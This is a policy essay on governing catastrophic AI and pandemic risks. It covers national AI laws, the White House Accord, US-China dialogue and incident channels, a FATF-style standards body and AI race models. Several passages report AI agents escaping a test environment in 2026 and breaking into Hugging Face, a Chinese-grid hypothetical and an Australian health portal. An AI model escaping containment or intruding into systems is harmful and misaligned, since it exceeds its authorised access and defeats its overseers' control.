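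*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) gave the British government a more detailed plan, listing things to do within twelve months. Ord evidently saw no conflict between such a list and a global body. The recommendations with a stated annual cost total about £53 million a year, compared with the more than £300 billion that Covid-19 cost Britain in 2020.

The government adopted several of them, at least in part. In 2022 it created a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office, although Ord and colleagues had wanted a chief risk officer with wider responsibility for how departments manage extreme risks. Its 2023 Biological Security Strategy set up the Biosecurity Leadership Council they had proposed. They had also suggested £35 million a year of computing power for safety research and other socially useful work, and a small scheme to bring AI experts into government. By the end of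 2023 the government had promised £300 million for a national AI computing resource and founded the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

Ministers were more cautious about recommendations that would have imposed binding requirements. *Future Proof* recommended screening every order of synthetic DNA for dangerous pathogens, and in 2024 the government issued voluntary guidance. The report also recommended keeping AI out of Britain's nuclear command systems. The Ministry of Defence promised in 2022 that humans would keep political control of nuclear weapons, which doesn't rule out using AI elsewhere in those systems. It is also hard to know how much credit *Future Proof* deserves, because the AI funding came after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent for governments.

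New Zealand is too small to change the chance of most catastrophes, so its best option is to survive them. It closed its border to almost all foreigners in March 2020, and in 2020 and 2021 fewer New Zealanders died than would have been expected without a pandemic. Few countries could copy this, since most have land borders and depend more on daily traffic across them.

In *Island Refuges for Surviving Nuclear Winter and Other Abrupt Sunlight-Reducing Catastrophes* (2022), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson found New Zealand to be one of five island countries most likely to cope with a nuclear winter, along with Australia, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. It could feed itself even with much smaller harvests. But they warned that it might still collapse if trade stopped, because it relies on imported fuel and makes few spare parts. Its only oil refinery stopped refining in 2022. A law that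 took effect in January 2025 made fuel importers hold about three weeks' supply of diesel, which would help in a shipping crisis but wouldn't last a winter without trade.

### Domestic rules for AI

Governments have passed more binding rules on advanced AI domestically than they have agreed with one another. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

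U.S. states have acted because Congress has not. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the laws of New York, California and Illinois, which all require large developers to publish a safety framework, a plan for finding and handling the worst risks. President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises, on 29 September 2026.

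| Rule | Outside check | Reporting a serious incident | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can test a model and order its withdrawal | To the Commission, without undue delay | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025; power to fine their developers from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | No compulsory audit | Within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
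| New York, RAISE Act | A state office reviews safety frameworks, with help from a new university centre | Within 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases | Starts 1 January 2027; registration open |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent audits | Similar to California | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| White House Accord | An auditor that each company hires | Internal teams and auditors report to a board committee | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

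Only the European rules allow a government to take a model off the market, which puts them close to "forbidding" on the scale of authority. Their fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the largest fine is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue for any of them. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), those developers must also give the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This is valuable because a model can do damage before it is sold.

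California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which AI agents escaped from a test and attacked the company. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) traces the gap to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. The statute defines reportable incidents mostly in terms of death, injury or a raised risk of catastrophe, which may explain why the break-in did not qualify.

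California then turned to older law. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair business practices. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's unsafe experiments. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

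The suit is still good evidence that a government will act against an industry it depends on. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of venture capital connected with the industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. But because a lawsuit comes after the harm, it can deter later careless tests but is no use against a catastrophe that the courts don't survive.

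The Accord does address the kind of failure that SB 53 missed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, companies promise to ensure their models don't break into computer systems, to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check the controls, and to put a board committee in charge. The government appoints no auditor, and the companies will work out the standards among themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the companies will in effect police themselves.

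CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines officials set when they met the signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) on 3 December. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the same January date. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the Accord sets no penalty for missing them.

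It is unclear how long the state laws will stand. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of the main federal attempts to override these laws has been a statute. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that it overrides only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Trump could veto the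 bill.

At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association for technology companies, argued that differing state rules burden small firms most. That is a weak objection to the three frontier laws, because their main duties fall on very large developers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, had a better proposal, which was to leave matters like fraud and children's safety to the states and make the federal government responsible for catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). By the same logic, catastrophic risks that cross national borders need international governance.

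### What a country can't do alone

A country that counts only the benefits to its own citizens undervalues protection that reaches everyone. In the example above, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 was worth $340 billion to the United States, which has 340 million people. Across the world's 8.2 billion people, the same reduction would save about 820,000 lives on average, worth $8.2 trillion at the same value per life. Governments would offer less than that in total, because people in poorer countries can't pay as much to avoid risk. A measure that achieved this reduction for $500 billion would fail a cost-benefit test that counted only Americans, even though its benefits to the world would far exceed its cost.

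The problem is worse for small countries. The same reduction in risk is worth only about $5.3 billion to New Zealand, with its 5.3 million people, so it would reject a $10 billion measure that the United States should fund alone. Shulman and Thornley describe a similar case, in which a $1 trillion measure is, on their cautious figures, too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. Each member of the group would also be tempted to let the others pay.

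National cost-benefit analysis also gives little weight to recovery after a catastrophe. A well-stocked refuge might let a few thousand survivors rebuild civilisation, which would keep a global catastrophe from becoming an existential one. But it would save hardly anyone now alive, so the ordinary test would justify spending very little on it. Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. They think $5 a year from each American, or $1.65 billion a year in total, would be enough to build extensive refuges.

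Some measures work whatever other countries do. Stockpiles of masks and fuel protect the people who own them, and so do shelters. Early warning is mostly in this group too, since a network that samples American wastewater would detect a new pathogen in America without any other country's permission. It would work better with sampling abroad, which could detect an outbreak before it reached the United States. Shulman and Thornley mention that the United States could pay other countries to let it monitor their water.

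Limits on dangerous development are different, because a country gets the full benefit only if others accept them too. Strict safety rules in American laboratories make an American leak less likely but do nothing about a leak in another country, and the pathogen would spread either way. Manfred Kohler, founder of the Regulatory Institute, writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks* that with biological risks, one state's failure can massively raise the cost to others or make the danger impossible to control. Shulman and Thornley's own list includes several steps that Washington can't take alone, such as reviving a missile treaty with Russia and giving the Biological Weapons Convention the power to investigate.

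How much AI development a national law can cover depends on which country passes it. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated in the state, wherever the company is based. The European Act applies when a company puts a model on the European market, and it exempts systems used only for defence or national security. A Chinese laboratory that sells in neither place, or works only for the army, is not covered by either law. But the United States has most of the world's AI supercomputing power, so a strong federal law could cover most frontier AI development without a treaty. Opponents reply that such a law would let China take the lead. Even if they are wrong, it would bind only the American share of development, and it would protect people less as China's share grew.

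Kohler suggests that a large state could extend its reach by adding a clause to every trade deal or other agreement it renews. The clause would let the state suspend its obligations if its partner failed to act against an urgent existential risk. Partners that refused the clause would lose the agreement. Like other trade penalties, the clause would put far more pressure on small countries than on China.

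## The case for targeted cooperation between rivals

Trade penalties put little pressure on the United States or China, so dangerous work in either country can be limited only with that country's consent. Supporters of targeted cooperation think the two governments can agree about a single danger that frightens both while still competing over almost everything else. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, and that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. States with very different world views have already acted together on the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation.

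In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) describes an American debate stuck between two extremes. One camp wants full treaties, although the two countries can't yet agree on which AI risks are the most serious. The other doubts that talks will achieve anything unless China is desperate. Singer, who works on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks doing nothing is the worst choice, because a model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it is American or Chinese.

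### When restraint pays

Some writers think rivals have reason to agree on much more than this. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. Wagman (2026) says in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that this holds only if each side is confident enough that the other is also holding back.

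An example with invented numbers shows how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose the government values the outcome at 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races while its rival holds back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Let p be the probability it assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is then worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better only if p is more than 1/2. A government that puts p at 40% will race, even though it would prefer that both held back.

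A government needs less confidence in its rival to join a narrow agreement, because it loses less if the rival cheats. If both promise to avoid only one kind of experiment, holding back while the rival cheats might be worth 0.8 instead of 0. Holding back is then better whenever p, the probability that the rival also holds back, is more than 1/6. Verification instead gives each government better grounds for believing that p is high.

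This argument assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. If a government valued racing alone at 4, racing would be worth 3p + 1, which is always more than the 3p from restraint, so it would race however confident it was that its rival would hold back. The case for targeted cooperation is therefore strongest for dangers where getting ahead gives no advantage, such as an AI system that attacks both countries' hospitals.

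A narrow agreement between rivals is most likely when both would suffer from the harm it aims to prevent, when complying reveals few secrets, and when each side can verify the other's compliance. Few proposals for AI meet all three conditions.

| Possible agreement | Would both sides lose? | What a government would reveal | Could the rival check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Almost nothing | No |
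| Each side reports serious AI accidents to the other | Yes, if the harm crosses the border | Failures at its own companies or agencies | Partly, since a victim may notice an intrusion |
| Joint tests of whether models help people make biological weapons | Yes | What its experts know about making weapons | Partly |
| A cap on training the largest models | The two sides may disagree | Where its computing clusters are and how it uses them | Only with inspections or chip monitoring |

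The nuclear promise is the easiest to make, although nobody can check that it is being kept without access to secret command systems. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that restraints like this are self-enforcing, because no party wants to stumble into a war. Each time both sides keep such a promise, they also add to a thin record on which they can base deeper cooperation. But a promise each side would have kept anyway does little to reduce the risk.

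### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed for eighteen months, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists competition in the AI industry and differences in values among the obstacles.

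When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a "protocol", mainly to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Relations over technology were bad. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an industrial scale, and Beijing had blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI product. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested leaving disputes such as chip exports to separate meetings to help the AI talks go better.

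The AI talks have nonetheless developed within the trade talks. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent, who leads on relations with China, worked out the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. According to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the two teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations just before the September summit. This put AI on the agenda of people who already met regularly. However, a trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

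Xi and Trump met again in Washington in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry gave a similar account and said the two countries would also sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement called it AI.

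In a speech in New York on 10 November, described in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences, but that the dialogue could guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

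Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its chip controls. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) judged that the trip had produced mainly agreements to keep talking, including one among Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

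It is much less clear whether the dialogue itself met in November, as both governments had promised. KJZZ and Global Times describe conversations between leaders, not a working session of AI officials, and neither reports that the incident channel has opened. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

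The most specific result was an understanding about military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) quotes Bessent as saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional war. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. An officer who approves a computer's list of 200 targets in ten minutes is "involved", though he has hardly decided anything. A single drone choosing its own target may not count as a major operation.

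### What the incident channel still needs

An incident channel would be most useful when one country mistakes an accident for an attack. Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American company and enter the network of a Chinese power grid. Engineers in Beijing see an intrusion from American servers and can't tell whether the US military is behind it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in 2026, so the risk is realistic.

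A telephone call alone wouldn't be enough, because a real attacker would also say it was an accident. The American official would have to give Chinese engineers data to compare with their own records, such as the addresses the agents used and the times they connected. The company might not want to share this, and American intelligence agencies might worry that it would reveal how they monitor networks. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

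The governments have not said what counts as an incident. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson includes both deliberate attacks that use AI and accidents in research. If the Hugging Face break-in happened across the Pacific, it would qualify under Triolo's definition but might not under Chan's, since the agents stole data but shut nothing down. The investor Stephen Wu has asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

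It is also unclear who would answer these notices. Triolo thinks each side needs dedicated technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institution. Sisson wants both leaders to hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems. Doing both probably requires two levels, with engineers handling most notices and passing the few that could start a war up to the leaders.

Finally, neither government has said what it must disclose, or how soon. Triolo says each would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, because a government can't disclose incidents it doesn't know about. The United States has such reporting only in part, through a few state laws and the White House Accord, under which companies report to their own boards. A federal reporting rule would help the channel more than another summit, and Washington could adopt one without Beijing's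 agreement.

### What rivals can safely share

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices raises the question of how much a country can share about AI safety without helping its rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) compares the risks of cooperating on verification, protocols, shared infrastructure and evaluations. Cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, leak sensitive information, or give the partner an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

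They judge verification and protocols to be the most suitable areas for cooperation. Verification research develops ways to check whether promises about AI are being kept, such as whether a data centre is running a larger training job than it declared. It makes sense for rivals to develop these methods together, because both sides have to trust them and the work does little to make models more capable. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps a company follows before releasing a model or after an AI agent escapes. A government can share a procedure without handing over a model or the data behind it.

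Evaluations are riskier when they concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To find out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, testers need to know which steps are hard and what a correct answer looks like. Their questions and marking scheme could guide weapon makers and would also show a rival what the country's experts know.

Only some of the information covered by Bessent's plan is safe to share. American officials could say how many weeks they test a model, what kinds of expert take part, and what result stops a release, but they couldn't share the test questions. Each side would then have to trust that the other's tests were hard enough. Joint research on verification might solve this kind of problem.

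### A standards body modelled on financial regulation

Robert Trager, a co-author of that study and co-director of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, has proposed a larger institution that would still avoid inspections. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, Trager (2026) accepts that there is little hope for now of a binding US-China treaty on the pace of AI development, and instead suggests an international standards body that governments could set up within months.

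His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It works as follows.

1. A small group starts it. FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration by the G7, a group of rich democracies, and had 16 members. Nobody had to ratify a treaty.
2. Members agree on standards, and each government writes them into its own law.
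3. Experts from other countries review those laws and the regulators who apply them. They don't inspect banks.
4. FATF publishes the names of countries that fall short. Countries on its grey list face closer monitoring, and it asks members to apply extra checks to dealings with those on its black list.
5. Banks do the rest. A bank that mishandles a risky client can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments, so many stop doing business with listed countries.

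The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has 40 members, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper, that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP on average when a country is put on FATF's grey list.

Wagman makes the same comparison in an earlier article (Fortune, 2026). She thinks finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes at identifiable sites, with tests that others could verify, whereas private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide.

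Trager's AI body would also begin with a summit declaration. Its standards could ban models that pose severe biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI systems to build their successors only under strict supervision that could stop them. Members would certify countries whose laws met the standards. They could refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or to sell those countries what they need to build AI. The Netherlands could withhold its lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and South Korea could withhold its memory chips. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already proposed certifying countries in this way and limiting exports of specialised hardware to those that failed. The agent break-ins have since given governments a more concrete reason to consider this approach.

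Cloud companies would play the part that banks play for FATF. Trager wants them to look for breaches by their customers and report them, according to *Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the article. Because the rule would apply in every member country, no provider would lose customers by obeying it. The analogy is weaker for the largest developers. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself.

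Trager points out that anyone can check whether a country has adopted the standards by reading its laws. Reading the laws wouldn't show whether they work, however. FATF's 2022 review found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily written its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still had great difficulty acting on them effectively. Similarly, a country could require AI safety evaluations without having anyone qualified to judge them.

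The pressure would also be much weaker on a great power. China already can't buy the most advanced Dutch lithography machines or Nvidia's best chips, so threatening to cut them off would have little effect. The body could offer access as a reward for good rules, but Washington would oppose that. Taiwan and the Netherlands supply things American companies can't do without, but both rely on the United States for their defence.

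FATF's record with powerful countries is mixed. Its reviewers found in 2016 that the United States failed to comply with the standard on revealing who owns companies, but FATF never put the country on its grey or black list. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but hasn't put Russia on the black list, its harshest penalty, despite Ukraine's requests. Peer review can push a great power to act for a while, but FATF has not blacklisted one.

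Trager would give the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, without exempting either from the rules. The seats would help persuade both countries to join, and the body would be strongest with both as members. But the consensus rule would let each country block its own listing, much as the permanent members of the Security Council can block sanctions on themselves. The body could probably stop a Gulf state from becoming a haven for unsafe laboratories, but it could not discipline the United States or China, where most of the danger arises.

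Trager thinks the body would be worth creating even if neither the United States nor China joined at first, because their companies would have to follow its rules to keep selling in Europe, India and Japan. The rules could plausibly cover products sold there, but a company could still develop a dangerous model and use it only at home. Trager also concedes that his scheme couldn't stop secret government programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections.

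### Talk, exclusion and the larger bargain

Critics can fairly say that the US-China record consists mostly of promises to talk. Two years after Lima, neither government has published a definition, a deadline or a way to check the other. Supporters reply that talking is useful at this stage. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University, told VOA that the realistic goal is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' friendship. That would be valuable, since Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But these contacts only help if somebody staffs them, so appointing the staff would be better evidence of progress than another warm communiqué.

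A bilateral arrangement also leaves out nearly everyone the danger affects. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals, and it would have received no warning through a line between Washington and Beijing. Palacio (2026), in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, argues that a framework for AI can be legitimate only if middle powers and developing countries have a voice as well as the countries at the frontier. The excluded countries may also have different priorities. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, notes that developed and developing countries see AI's risks very differently.

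For a hotline, this objection is weak. The two countries with the most powerful systems can reduce the risk of war between them without binding anyone else, and everyone benefits if they succeed. The objection is much stronger against a standards body, because excluded countries would face penalties under rules they didn't write. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to FATF's standards, but only 40 members set them. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, has proposed an AI body that would concentrate power further. Governments as a group would have twice as many votes as companies and other non-state members, and each government's share would depend on how many qualifying AI companies it hosts. If the United States hosted half of those companies, its government would control a third of all the votes.

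The Australian Institute of International Affairs offers the partial answer that middle powers can convene talks and draft standards that rivals would never propose to each other. Trager's model depends on such countries because they make the machines and materials that make the penalties effective. A country like Barbados, with no chip industry and a small market, would have much less influence, so the UN's talks would still matter to it.

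Analysts doubt that the narrow agreements will soon lead to a much larger one. Chan thinks Trump's belief that the United States is ahead makes him more willing to approve talks, but calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that September's limited results may be near the limit of what the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. But he thinks dialogue can build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

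If McGuire is right, the two governments can still prevent an accidental hack from turning into a military crisis, and perhaps make it harder for terrorists to get dangerous models, but they would have no agreement that slows the development of systems nobody can control. Singer also warns that agreeing only on what is possible today could lock both countries into rules that become obsolete as the technology changes. A list of reportable incidents written in 2027 may not cover the failures that occur in 2029, so the agreement would need to include a date for revising it.

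## The case for winning the competition first

Some people conclude that if the United States and China can agree only on steps that require little sacrifice, safety depends on who is ahead. They expect a rival to break any pact that matters because it would gain by doing so. In their view, a global body would bind only the countries that obey it, and those countries would fall behind. They argue that a country with a clear lead has room to be careful and can later set safe terms for everyone else.

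The Soviet Union gave advocates of winning first a good reason to distrust treaties. It helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after the treaty took effect, even though the United States had already given up its own. This is strong evidence against treaties without inspectors, but much weaker evidence against treaties with them.

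### Washington's refusal

The American government has repeatedly rejected central control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a UN debate that Washington rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, as Axios (2025) reported. That autumn the United States told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive". Kratsios (2026) defended this position in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, arguing that governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that centralized bureaucracies would hold back adoption.

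President Trump went further at the General Assembly in September 2026, calling international control of AI a "globalist scheme" (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He also told delegates that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" (Stan 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*).

China is the other reason. The administration's AI Action Plan includes countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Beijing's support for UN rules as partly an attempt to blunt the American lead. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. A country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the leader, so suspicion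 of China's motives is reasonable, but a rule can suit China and still make Americans safer.

Washington is open to some cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw possible benefits in working with allies on some security threats, and the administration has agreed to talks with Beijing.

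But these statements aren't a plan for reducing existential risk by winning. Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation", and Trump compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses. A government that doesn't believe in the danger has little reason to use its lead to be more cautious.

### What a lead is supposed to buy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the danger seriously but still wants America to win. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. Any government that understood AI well enough to want a safety treaty would also understand how much it could gain by breaking one. He thinks no treaty would hold if a lead of a few months might be decisive.

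His alternative is for democracies to get well ahead and use part of their lead to work on safety. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, could stop for six months to fix a control problem and still be ahead. Once the democracies were securely ahead, they could offer rivals a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a similar combination of military superiority and shared benefits the same year.

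The plan fails if the rival can steal the leader's technology. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and an AI model is a file that a thief can copy.

The case for winning first also assumes that China is racing to build superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a plan by Alibaba's chief executive to spend more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear determined to race. If they are right, an American push to win could start the race.

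### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution competitors would give up for speed. Each of *n* teams, which could also be states, has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

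A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Losing to a rival is worst for the team when *e* is 1, because it then considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two states with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 don't know how capable either of them is, and both choose a safety level of 0.8. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If one drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises to about 51%, a gain of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. It loses 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 because it is slightly more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger, so both states keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%, although both would have been better off with full safety. In general, *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

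Now suppose the states know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could overtake it by choosing just under 0.2. The follower would then have almost a 20% chance of success, rather than the zero it gets if the leader wins. To remove this incentive, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. With a lead of 0.8, the chance of disaster would be 20%. The average gap between two random capabilities is a third, so the average risk is two thirds.

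The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| What each state knows | Two rivals, *e* = 1 | Two rivals, *e* = 0.5 | Five rivals, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

In this model, more rivals, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more knowledge all make a disaster more likely. A state that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions, whereas a state with no information hedges. The percentages aren't forecasts, since they depend on assumptions such as disaster being certain if a state takes no precautions.

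The model partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win. But chance sets the teams' capabilities in the model, so they can't widen the lead by spending more. If the United States and China both spend heavily to get ahead, the gap may not change. The result about knowledge is a problem for verification, because inspectors might reveal how close the race is. However, the teams in the model choose their precautions alone, whereas inspections are meant to enforce a joint choice. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects.

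### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want the United States to compete hard without trying to win outright. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think a bid for dominance would fail because rivals would sabotage it. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side dares to attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

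A state that feared a rival's project would start by spying on it. It might then secretly corrupt the training data to weaken the model, or openly attack the data centre's power and cooling systems. Missiles would come later, if at all. As a further step, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

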